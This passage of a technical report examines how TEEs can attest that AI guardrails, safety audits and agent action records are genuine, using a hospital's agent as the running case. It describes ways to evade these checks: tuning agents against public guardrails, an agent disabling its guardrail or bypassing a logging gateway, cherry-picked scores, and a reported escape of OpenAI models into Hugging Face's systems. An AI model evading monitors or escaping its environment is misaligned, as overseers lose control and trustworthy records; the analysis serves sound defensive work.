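The profile limits what AEGIS can detect at the hospital. The agent needs permission to open patients' records and send messages, and AEGIS counts the bytes transferred but doesn't interpret them. If the agent sends one patient's record to another patient through the approved mail server, it may not break any rule. If the records are in a database, the operating system may detect only a permitted connection, not which record the agent requested.

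In AEGIS, Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker lacks root access (full administrative control of the machine) and that the kernel, the collector and the scheduling software are trustworthy. These assumptions suit a research cluster whose operator wants to catch hijacked agents, but the hospital's supplier has root access to its own servers. It could alter the collector to omit a forbidden action and still sign the bundle correctly, so the hospital would need separate proof that the approved monitor was running.

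## Proving that a guardrail or safety test was run

The supplier can prove to the hospital that an approved monitor ran on its servers. To do so, it runs the monitor inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and has the hardware sign a record of the result. The same method can show that a model got a certain score on a safety test.

### A public program with a private input

Suppose f is a program whose source code anyone can read, x is an input that the checker knows, and s is an input that the supplier wants to keep private. The program runs inside a TEE and produces a result:

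r = f(x, s)

The hardware records f's measurement, m, when the program starts. After computing the result, r, the program hashes x and r together to get d, and the hardware signs m and d. The checker verifies the signature and m as with any quote, then hashes x and r together and compares the hash with d.

If everything matches, the checker knows that this program produced r from x and some private input s, but learns nothing about s beyond what r reveals.

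The checker also doesn't learn which s the supplier used. If s is a model, the supplier could use a different one each time. To prevent this, f can also hash s and include the hash in the signed document. The hospital could then recognise the same model later without seeing its weights.

The second comparison works only if someone can build the published source code into exactly the program that the hardware measured. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that just one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and getting a different measurement. If nobody can rebuild it, the hospital knows that some fixed program ran, but not what it does.

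### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, apply this method to a developer who advertises a guardrail but might skip or alter it. The guardrail must be open source, while the agent stays private. The protocol works as follows:

1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The TEE measures the wrapper as it starts.
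2. The wrapper loads the agent as its private input. The measurement doesn't cover the agent.
3. A user sends a message. The wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail.
4. The TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the message and the reply.
5. The user checks the signed document against the published wrapper, the message and the reply.

The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Amazon's virtualisation software isolates these TEEs, so users must trust Amazon. Inside the enclave, a local relay is the agent's only route to a language model, so the agent cannot bypass the guardrail by contacting a model directly.

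Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering:

| What they changed | What failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | The measurement | 10 of 10 |
| One random byte of the signed document | The signature | 100 of 100 |
| The reply shown to the user | The hash of the message and reply | 100 of 100 |

In each case, a hash or signature directly covered what was changed, so even one miss would have pointed to a programming error. The tests show that the code works, but they did not include attempts to fool the guardrail or break out of the wrapper.

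Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. Writing replies and running the guardrails took 25–38% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary server. Creating a proof added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. They report an average slowdown of 34%, which matches their two measurements with Llama Guard, but the average of all four measurements is 30%. Response times varied widely between requests. Loki took about 20 seconds in the enclave, so the choice of guardrail can affect response time far more than the proof does.

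The enclave needed a machine costing $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run the same agent. It costs more because the enclave must hold its whole software environment in memory. A hospital could easily afford the machine, which would cost about $138 over 30 days instead of $7.50, before any charges for the models.

### What gets past an attested guardrail

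In a test by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. The unsafe examples it missed would have passed with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also run a private copy and adjust the agent until harmful replies get through. If the agent can run arbitrary commands in the enclave, it could even disable the guardrail after the hardware has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting what the developer keeps private to prompts, which cannot execute anything. The hospital's agent needs tools to open records and send messages, so under that rule those tools would have to be part of the measured program.

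The models ran outside the enclave. The agent called GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, through an outside service, and the guardrail called Llama Guard through another, OpenRouter. The wrapper's public code shows which services it contacts, and the wrapper can check that it has reached them, but it cannot check which weights they use. If OpenRouter had served a weaker version of Llama Guard, the proof would still have been valid. The hospital would also be sending patients' letters to both services. A stronger design would run Llama Guard inside the TEE and build the hash of its weights into the wrapper.

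The team's demonstration on Telegram, a messaging service, is also weak because it hashes only the reply and not the user's message. A supplier could present a genuine reply to one question as the answer to another. For example, a patient asking about two medicines could be sent a "Yes, you can take both" that was written about a different pair, and the proof would not reveal the switch because it doesn't cover the question.

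The published example from that demonstration also shows why users must check the hash themselves. A user asks whether to invest $20,000 of savings in a new digital token. The agent's reply begins "No. You should not put the entire", and the agent adds that the signed document contains this exact response. The document actually begins "No. Do not put the whole". The agent wrote one version for signing and another for the user, so the displayed reply would fail the check. The guardrail should have examined both versions, but the proof covers only the signed one.

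### Attestable Audits

A guardrail runs on every message, whereas a safety test can take place once, before the hospital sends any letters. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose a way to test a model when the developer won't hand over its weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. Users can then check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

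The design has three stages, each run inside a TEE. As with the Weight Custody Manifest, the other parties check the TEE's attestation, then encrypt their files so that only that TEE can open them.

1. **Preparation.** This stage is optional. The developer sends the full model, and the TEE compresses it, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation linking the two hashes.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the model, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and publishes a single overall score, with an attestation linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test.
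3. **Use.** A new TEE downloads the earlier attestations from a transparency log and loads the model. It shuts down if the model's hash is wrong. Otherwise, it returns each reply with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

Liu and Tsai found that the information published about compressed models was rarely enough to reproduce a file. The preparation stage helps with this problem because the hardware attests to the compression, so nobody has to repeat it.

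The paper's pseudocode for the audit stage signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score. This appears to be a slip, because according to the text the attestation covers all three. Code that followed the pseudocode literally would let someone attach a different score to a valid signature.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves ran the model on a CPU with limited memory, so the team compressed it to 4-bit precision. They used 500 prompts from each of three public tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarisation) and ToxicChat (real user messages, some meant to provoke harmful replies). The table compares the enclave with an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores, and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

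| | Enclave | Plain CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that its prototype costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure is for a plain CPU without the enclave. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Little of this comes from the protection itself, which slowed the model by only about 10%. The rest comes from running without a GPU and from needing a machine twice as expensive, because the host system keeps some of the cores.

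A one-off test is affordable at these prices, since 100,000 tokens cost less than $6. The use stage is less practical because, at 1.84 tokens per second, a 200-token reply to a patient would take nearly two minutes.

### Laminator and PAL\*M

A TEE can attest to more than a model's accuracy on a test. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) also covers fairness, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, the make-up of the training data, and the training process. A small program inside the TEE measures the chosen property and signs the result with hashes of the model and data. The developer can publish the result in a model card, the short document that commonly accompanies a released model.

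The experiments used an older Intel TEE without a GPU and classifiers of up to 15 million parameters, far smaller than a modern language model. Attesting to an accuracy score added at most 0.35% to the running time, but attesting to a single prediction added between 40% and nearly 4,000%. The hardware took around 30 milliseconds to sign, while the smallest model ran in less than one.

A faster method uses the hardware once, to attest to a signing key inside the TEE, and then signs each prediction with that key in software. The paper's table lists the remaining overhead as 0.17–1.17%, but the times in the same table work out at 17–117%, so the listed figures seem to be fractions mislabelled as percentages. The program still hashed the whole model for every prediction.

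*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to language models on an NVIDIA H100. The system can attest to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), compression, test scores, single answers and whole conversations.

Some datasets are too large for the TEE's protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the supplier controls. If the program hashed the test questions first and read them again later, the supplier could swap in easier questions in between. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program uses it.

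Training programs usually read records in random order, so the standard way of chaining hashes would give a different value each time. The system multiplies the hashes instead. Suppose three records have the toy hashes 5, 8 and 3, and the system keeps the remainder after dividing their product by 97. In any order, the product is 120, which leaves 23. If someone changed the third record so that its hash became 4, the product would be 160, which leaves 63. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime number in place of 97. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so a supplier can't secretly rearrange the records.

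These are the times for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the same work in confidential mode without the extra attestation:

| Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU test, questions held in memory | 7.73 minutes | 7.93 minutes |
| MMLU test, questions read from disk | 7.80 minutes | 8.78 minutes |
| Single answer | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| Conversation test with 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

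Producing the single answer took almost three times as long, mainly because the program spent 27 seconds hashing the 15-gigabyte model. The paper reports this overhead as 66%, which is its share of the longer time. In the conversation test, hashing took only about 28 seconds in total for all 50 prompts, which makes it more practical to give the hospital evidence that a specific model produced a specific reply.

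Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, software that searches for logical flaws in security protocols, to confirm that the protocol provides the guarantees they wanted. They assumed that secrets stored in the hardware would not leak, and they excluded side channels and physical attacks.

### Whether confidential GPUs have lowered the cost

Schnabl and colleagues expected that confidential GPUs could cut their system's overhead to as little as fivefold. Later measurements suggest it could fall much further. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost nothing for a 70-billion-parameter one. Even the 39% throughput loss that Asad and Grunseid measured with unpatched software would raise GPU time per token by only about 64%. The enclave's 48-fold gap came mostly from using a CPU, so a confidential GPU removes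 most of it.

These comparisons don't include all the time and expense involved. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or starting the confidential virtual machine took, which could matter in a test that lasts only a few minutes. In PAL\*M's tests, producing the attestation took less than two seconds. Schnabl and colleagues used the price of an L40S GPU, but an H100 usually costs more to rent.

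Larger models have also become easier to test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says TEEs could be used to prove that a particular safety evaluation produced a particular result. It also says the technology needs more research and development before regulators could depend on it, mainly because confidential mode didn't support several GPUs at once. Asad and Grunseid have since run models on four and eight confidential GPUs. Nobody appears to have published a complete Attestable Audits trial on such hardware.

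### What a genuine score says about the model in use

Duddu and colleagues write that attestation guarantees which computation took place, but not that it was correct. They suggest that a trusted organisation should separately certify the quality of the test data. Even with good data, a score can mislead the hospital.

The enclave's toxicity rate of 2.4% means 12 toxic replies out of 500. With so few cases, chance could have shifted the result, and the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%. The signature authenticates the number but doesn't make it more precise. Another model decided which replies counted as toxic, so its mistakes also affect the score.

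The developer may also have tested a different version of the model from the one it deployed. Attestable Audits lets a developer test a compressed copy as an approximation of the full model it deploys. The attestation proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the paper's own test, the full model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU, although the context size also differed. The full model also produced slightly more toxic replies, so a higher accuracy score doesn't guarantee that a model is safer.

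Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so an old score no longer matches the new model. The hospital would then notice that nobody has tested the new version. Chantasantitam and colleagues propose linking attestations in a chain, which could show that the new model was derived from the tested one. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the hospital shouldn't assume that the old score still applies.

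Some forms of fine-tuning leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. If the server hashes only the original weights, the old score will still appear to apply to the fine-tuned model. The hospital should require the measured program to hash any adapter too, or to refuse to load one.

Giving a model tools can change a system's behaviour without changing the model's weights. The three tests Schnabl and colleagues used evaluate a model's answers, summaries and chat replies. They don't show what the model does when it can open patients' records and send messages. The hospital needs a test of the complete agent, with its instructions, tools and guardrail, and the signed document should include hashes of all of them.

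A developer might also publish only its best result. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the highest scorer. Attestation alone wouldn't prevent this. Suppose each of 27 versions independently has a 2.4% chance of giving a toxic reply to any prompt. On a 500-prompt test, they would average 12 toxic replies, but the best of the 27 would typically have only about six. Attestation would verify that version's score of about 1.2%, even though its true rate is 2.4%.

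With Laminator or PAL\*M, a developer can, on its own, run a public test as often as it likes. In Attestable Audits, the auditor has to send the encrypted test to each new TEE, so the auditor can count the runs and report them all.

Another weakness of public tests is that their questions may appear in a model's training data, so an attested score may partly measure memorisation. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Another study found that leaked questions raise scores more in larger models.

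Trask and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks with a double-blind test, in which the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU. The questions came from a private part of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. Both sides checked the machine's attestation before uploading anything, and the evaluator received only overall results.

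Each side may also want to hide some of its code, but hidden code could leak the other side's secrets. The system therefore lets a side hide parts of its program if those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the TEE. The other side can read everything else before agreeing to the run.

The pilot used Google's cloud to test Google's model, so the company that should not see the questions also had physical access to the machine. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would need the hardware maker's help to break the protection, but the physical attacks on recent Intel and AMD processors weaken that argument. Trask and colleagues' figure for the computing overhead, under 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article.

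Keeping the questions private reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't make them relevant to patients' letters. In a second test of the same model, Singapore's AI safety institute supplied private prompts about harmful content in the local context. The hospital could likewise write its own test and give the complete agent fictional records. The test could include letters from patients with similar names and letters containing hidden instructions.

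## Joining actions, platform and build history in one record

Suppose a patient complains that the agent sent her test results to a stranger. The supplier can give the hospital a signed record of the message, an attestation quote from the server and a build record for the software. If these are separate files, the supplier could pair the message with a quote from another day or machine, even if all three are genuine. The signature on the message record doesn't prevent this, because it identifies the key but not the software that held it.

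The remedy is to bind the files together, usually by putting a hash of one inside a signed part of another so that nobody can swap either unnoticed. The proposed formats for such joined records are all drafts or previews.

### Putting an action's hash in the quote

Sokolov binds action records to quotes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Whoever requests a quote can give the TPM a short piece of data to sign along with the measurements. Normally this is just the verifier's nonce. Sokolov combines the nonce with a hash of the action's outcome, in essence:

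signed data = H(hash of outcome ‖ nonce)

The exchange works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The agent acts, and its software writes an action record with the authority for the action, the inputs, the tool calls and the outcome.
3. The software hashes the outcome, combines the result with the nonce and passes it to the TPM.
4. The TPM signs this value together with the machine's measurements, which should include one for the model.
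5. The verifier repeats the calculation in step 3, using the record it received and the nonce it sent. It compares the result with the value in the quote, and the measurements with the reference values.

The toy hash function from earlier, the remainder after division by 97, shows how this lets the verifier detect a changed outcome or a reused quote. Suppose the outcome's hash is 41 and the nonce is 26. The TPM signs 52, the hash of 4126. If the supplier presents a different outcome with hash 44, the verifier hashes 4426 and gets 61, which doesn't match the quote. If the supplier reuses the old quote after the verifier has sent a new nonce, 73, the verifier expects 2, the hash of 4173, but the quote still contains 52.

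The check produces two verdicts. The first, based on the action record and the policy in force, is "authorised", "unauthorised" or "indeterminate". The second, based on the quote, is "attested" if the measurements match, "contested" if they don't, and "expired" if the evidence is too old. An action can be authorised but contested, for example when the agent had permission to send a reply but the quote shows a different model.

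Sokolov ran four tests:

| Test | What Sokolov changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Nothing | Attested |
| Different model | The model's measurement | Contested |
| Old quote | The nonce, while presenting the first quote again | Expired |
| Forged outcome | The outcome, while presenting the first quote again | Rejected before any verdict |

The results show that the hashes and signatures fit together as designed. They provide little evidence about security on a real server, because Sokolov used an emulated TPM and a stand-in model measurement. The verifier was a minimal program that didn't check manufacturers' endorsements. Sokolov also invented the action and made it authorised from the start, so the tests produced only three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts.

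Even on real hardware, a TPM signs whatever hash it receives. If the agent's software sends a message to one patient and records that it went to another, the quote will cover the false record just as it would a true one. Measuring the recording program helps, because the hospital then knows which code wrote the record and can have someone read that code.

### A second test with a working verifier

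Later in 2026, Sokolov submitted the idea to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as a draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026). The draft reports another experiment, again with an emulated TPM but this time using Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison returned "affirming" for the approved state. It returned "contraindicated" both when the measured outcome differed from the expected one and when Sokolov altered one byte of the signed quote.

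The experiment also showed that Veraison's reference code for TPM quotes checked the signature and the measurements but never compared the nonce in the quote with the one for that session. An old quote could therefore have passed as affirming, although Sokolov didn't submit one. The fix is to extract the nonce and reject the evidence if it differs from the expected value. Sokolov notes that the code was maintained by the community and was not a production service. A hospital could check its own verifier for the same fault by sending it an old quote.

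The second experiment would also need changes before it suited patients' letters. It placed the outcome's hash in one of the TPM's registers, so the reference value had to include the correct outcome in advance, but nobody knows a reply's hash before the agent has written it. The first experiment avoids this problem by keeping the outcome separate from the measurements.

The draft also specifies that an action record should contain an identifier for the action and hashes of the authority, the requested action, the outcome and the platform evidence. Sokolov's example is an agent with permission to pay one supplier up to a fixed sum before a deadline. Before accepting the record, the relying party checks that the permission is valid, that it covers this payee and amount, and that the hashes match the records it has seen. It also checks that nobody has used the action's identifier before. The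 outcome is the payment service's own result, which is better evidence than the agent's account. For the hospital, the equivalent would be a delivery receipt from its mail server.

The record must contain a hash of the quote, and the quote must cover the outcome in the record. If the quote doesn't cover the outcome, someone with the record-signing key can write a different outcome and point to the same quote.

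Each record can also include a hash of the previous one, which exposes later changes to older records. A supplier could still delete the most recent records or show different chains to different people, but a transparency log would make both harder.

Hashing doesn't always keep a record private. If the agent sends a standard message confirming an appointment, an outsider could hash many combinations of names and dates until one matched the recorded hash. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but the hospital must then keep that value to check the record later.

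### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format that puts more of the assurance stack into one signed file. OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The format combines several existing standards and drafts:

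- **EAT (Entity Attestation Token)** is a common format for signed claims about a device or program. TRACE uses it as the envelope for the whole record.
- **EAR (EAT Attestation Results)** is a draft format for a verifier's findings, including verdicts such as "affirming".
- **SLSA** describes how someone built the software.
- **SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust)** is a design for entering signed statements in transparency logs.
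- **SPIFFE** gives running programs names and certificates to prove them.

AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026), the project's own description, includes an example record for an agent that processes payments. The table lists the record's main fields and the evidence a checker would need to confirm each one.

| Field | Content in the example | Evidence needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A SPIFFE name for the agent | A certificate from the system that issues such names |
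| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Proof that measured code hashed the weights it ran |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | The hardware's quote |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, and whether the software enforces them | A quote that covers the rules and settings |
| Data class | "Confidential" | The reasons for the label |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool log and a count of three calls | The log, and a quote for the program that wrote it |
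| Build provenance | SLSA level 2, the builder and a hash | The build service's signed record |
| Appraisal | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | The verifier's signed result |
| Log entry | An address in a public registry | An inclusion proof |
| Key | The public key that checks the record's signature | A quote that covers this key |

### Measured and asserted fields

AgenTrust describes every field as independently verifiable, but the example alone doesn't contain enough evidence for this. It includes a measurement without the attestation quote needed to verify it, so a reader sees only a number that some software copied into a file. Siddique (2026) states in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that a record from real confidential hardware can be traced to the chip maker's root of trust.

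Even when the quote is valid, the hardware has measured only a few of the record's fields. It can attest to the software that started and, if that software requests it, to hashes of the rules, the settings and the signing key. Software fills in the rest. Because the signature covers every field, a value that software only asserted can look as well supported as one the hardware measured.

The published example happens to show how this can go wrong. Its issue time, a count of seconds, converts to 23 June 2025, but the name of its log entry gives 23 June 2026, and the model version appears to date from October 2025. This is only a sample, but software could sign a real record with the same contradiction, and the signature would be valid.

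An assertion by a measured program is still better than one by an unknown program. How much better depends on whether the program could observe what it reports. A gateway that handles every tool call can count those calls correctly if its code is sound. It can't observe whether a file is confidential, so it must rely on a label or rule that a person wrote. It also can't observe which weights another company's server has loaded.

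### Who computes the hash of a closed model

The example names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gives a hash of its weights, which Anthropic doesn't release. An agent that uses the model through Anthropic's service only exchanges text with it over the network, so the customer can't compute the hash. Anthropic, or a cloud company that hosts the model for it, would have to supply the value.

An IETF draft by Sharif would have providers sign their models' weights, tie signing keys to particular running copies and sign every output. One threat it addresses is a provider quietly substituting a weaker model. But a signature alone can't stop a provider from using the same key after the swap. To prevent that, hardware would have to release the key only to measured software that had loaded the approved weights.

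The software could check the weights as it loads them. The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists authenticated encryption as one method. With this method, decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. The hospital would still need evidence that the provider encrypted the right model.

If the hospital has only a hash of the secret weights, it would also need a test result with the same hash, as in Attestable Audits, to tell whether the model is the one that passed a safety test.

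The field is much more useful if the supplier runs an open-weight model inside its own trusted execution environment (TEE). Measured software can then hash the model files itself, and the hospital can compare the result with the developer's signed release. In announcing TRACE, OPAQUE (2026) makes the related point that having the weights doesn't prove that the approved model ran unmodified.

### The gateway that produces the records

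AgenTrust also publishes cMCP, a program that produces TRACE records. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for agents to call tools, and cMCP is a gateway between an agent and its tools. It runs inside a TEE, checks each call against written rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or removes part of the data. It adds each decision to a hash chain and signs a record of the session.

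The gateway's attestation has changed since its release. The documentation from June, *cMCP* (2026), mentions measuring only the rules. A later version, AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), adds the gateway's own code and its settings, which determine whether the gateway enforces the rules. In "advisory" mode it logs a violation but lets the call proceed, and in "silent" mode it doesn't log the violation either. A supplier could load the approved rules, switch to advisory mode and still produce the right hash for the rules, so the hospital should check the mode as well.

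In June, the gateway also fell back to ordinary software if it found no suitable hardware. The later version won't start in that case unless the operator has chosen a test mode. Records from test mode have a signature but no hardware evidence, so a valid signature alone doesn't show that a TEE was used.

By default, the gateway accepts a hardware attestation for 24 hours and produces one signed record per session. The operator can choose a record for every call instead. Siddique argues that per-call records suit the July 2026 version of MCP, which no longer keeps sessions. Successive requests can go to different servers, so one server may not handle the whole exchange.

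The record might do little to resolve the patient's complaint. The per-call entries give the tool's name, the class of data and the decision, so they could confirm that the agent sent a message and that the rules allowed it. To learn who received the message, the hospital would need a fuller log from the supplier or evidence from the mail server. The tool servers are outside the TEE, and Siddique lists covering them as future work.

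The gateway also records only the calls that pass through it. If an agent contacts a mail server directly, that contact is not recorded. To prevent this, the supplier has to block every other route, for instance with network rules. AgenTrust offers a sandbox for agents on Linux but labels it experimental.

This weakens part of OPAQUE's case for TRACE. In its announcement, the company cites the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. That is true, but a model that finds an unexpected way out of its environment may also bypass the gateway, and the record would then omit the most important actions.

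The example record also shows more than cMCP could produce at first. AgenTrust lists NVIDIA's H100 among the platforms that TRACE 0.1 supports, but both versions of cMCP's documentation mark GPU attestation as planned. In July, Siddique said that work on entering records in a public log was in progress and that build provenance for the gateway would come later. By then, the project had tested its verifiers on genuine AMD and Intel evidence from two public clouds, but not yet on genuine evidence from TPMs.

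### TRACE's status and exclusions

AgenTrust released version 0.1 on 23 June 2026 as a developer preview and warned that the format might change before version 1.0. The later cMCP documentation labels its records with a version 0.2 profile but still describes the software as a preview. The two labels also use different domain names, so a verifier that accepts only the 0.1 label would reject the newer records.

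On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over stewardship of TRACE from OPAQUE. The foundation calls TRACE a joint effort of five organisations, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes OPAQUE as the developer and the other four as supporters. A neutral host makes it easier for other companies to take part, but TRACE is still a preview and not yet an agreed standard.

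OPAQUE still has a commercial interest in the outcome. Siddique, who works there, proposes that anyone should be able to produce the evidence for free, while companies charge for vouching for it at scale. He compares this with the certificates that identify websites. He also acknowledges that such companies could concentrate trust again, and that a format tends to change to suit its largest user.

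The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE within ten weeks from PyPI, the main site for Python packages. This is weak evidence of use, because automated test systems can download the same package many times a day and anyone can try the software on a laptop without special hardware. The figure doesn't show how many organisations use TRACE, or whether any rely on its records in production.

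Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, reports that the project's documentation excludes side-channel attacks on the TEE and doesn't offer a record of the model's reasoning. Mboizi adds that a valid record doesn't prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. According to Siddique, attestation also can't show that the rules were the right ones, and it assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the machine.

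### Drafts at the IETF

EAT is the most settled of the formats that TRACE and Sokolov build on. The IETF published it in 2025 as RFC 9711, a proposed standard. EAR and the vocabulary behind its verdicts, *Attestation Results* (2026), are drafts that an IETF working group has adopted but can still change. *Attestation Results* says that a relying party need not treat different types of TEE as equivalent, so an "affirming" verdict may deserve more confidence on one platform than on another.

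Sokolov's proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which expires after six months unless its author renews it. Sokolov asks the working group whether existing mechanisms already cover the idea. The Veraison experiment covered only the platform side of three of the draft's six test cases and left out replayed quotes, substituted outcomes and misused permissions. The draft also does not define a complete EAT profile, which would fix the exact encoding, so two companies could follow the draft and still produce incompatible records.

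Birkholz, Heldt and Steele propose a broader record in *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), an individual draft from February on agent conversation records. Their common format would cover whole conversations between agents and the people or programs they deal with. Attestation evidence would show how the conversation was recorded, and SCITT would let auditors check the record afterwards. A working copy, *verifiable agent conversations*, includes fields for the session, the agent, the recording program and the environment. It also compares the format with record-keeping requirements in the EU's AI Act and in security rules for card payments.

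For the patient's complaint, a conversation record could be more useful than a TRACE record because it could include the letter and the reply. It would also contain medical information, so the hospital couldn't publish it in a log and would have to restrict who could read it. The hospital could instead publish only a hash of the record, made with a secret random value, and an authorised investigator could later check the full record against it.

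Another individual draft, by Kühlewind and Birkholz, covers the chain of authority when people and agents delegate work. As Sokolov describes it, an auditor could compare the agent's records with records of who delegated the task, when permissions changed and what the receiving service did. If the hospital runs the mail server, its record of the message doesn't depend on the supplier's hardware or software, so it provides independent evidence that a quote or a signature from the supplier can't.

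These proposals share some components but aren't interchangeable. EAT standardises the envelope and common fields such as the issue time and the nonce, but it doesn't define what counts as an action's outcome or an enforced policy. A verifier for TRACE would need new code to interpret Sokolov's fields, and someone would have to decide which fields in the two formats mean the same thing.

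## Monitoring a model whose data the operator cannot see

If the supplier runs the hospital's agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the supplier's staff cannot read the letters or the replies. This protects patients, but it also rules out the monitoring OpenAI uses on its internal coding agents, where people read suspicious sessions. A person or program has to read a message to judge it, and confidential computing is meant to stop the operator from reading it.

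Monitoring should look for harm the agent causes itself, for example by obeying instructions hidden in a letter, and for misuse by a person, such as a clerk who uses the agent to look up neighbours' records. The supplier and the model's developer also worry that a customer could use the model for something dangerous and would be unlikely to report itself.

### Losing the history

Many private AI services also erase everything about a request once they have answered it. This removes the history a monitor would need to detect misuse spread over many sessions.

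Suppose a sign of misuse, such as asking for a home address, appears in 1% of ordinary users' requests and 10% of a misuser's. One occurrence means little, but a monitor that could link 100 requests from the same person might flag anyone who showed the sign at least five times. If the requests are independent, it would flag about 98% of misusers and only 0.3% of ordinary users. A monitor that keeps no data between requests cannot count these occurrences.

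### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how it handles a request:

1. The user's device checks that the available servers are running software listed in a public transparency log. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
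2. The request carries a single-use credential, which proves that it is legitimate without showing who sent it. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address.
3. The server answers, then deletes the user's data. Each time it restarts, it also discards the encryption keys for its data storage, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

Apple's staff have no remote command line or debugging tools on these servers, even during an outage. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave them. This rule could allow a count of refused requests but not a copy of a suspicious request. Apple's overview doesn't describe a monitor for misuse.

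Apple promises to publish the software for every production release, so researchers can look for new logging that collects too much. However, it may publish the software up to 90 days after the release enters the transparency log, so a harmful change could run for weeks before outsiders can inspect it.

Because the credentials are anonymous, Apple also could not link one person's requests even if the servers kept them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports one exception, a fraud check that passes eight bits of undisclosed information when Apple issues credentials. Eight bits can take 256 values. If a million users were divided evenly among these values, about 3,900 would share each one, so the signal could identify a group but not a person.

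In 2026 Apple extended the system to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres, for tasks that include agents using tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the same privacy requirements apply, but that the full protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

Private Cloud Compute runs Apple's own features, so the hospital couldn't host its agent there. The hospital's supplier could use a commercial product such as Model Vault Encrypted from the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says the product runs models in a confidential virtual machine and uses an Intel service as the verifier.

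### Meta's classifiers inside the TEE

Meta's Private Processing provides AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the system hides the user's identity and keeps no messages after a session. The user's phone resends the conversation with each request, so a classifier can read its earlier turns but not the user's other conversations.

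The design includes monitoring by some of the models inside the TEE, which classify the text they receive. Meta records the thresholds for these "integrity checks" in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes one of these models, Output Guard, which checks whether message summaries meet Meta's standards. Meta says it designed the system so that the company cannot learn the classifiers' results, even from the amount of traffic they receive. Output Guard could therefore stop a bad summary without Meta learning what it contained or who requested it.

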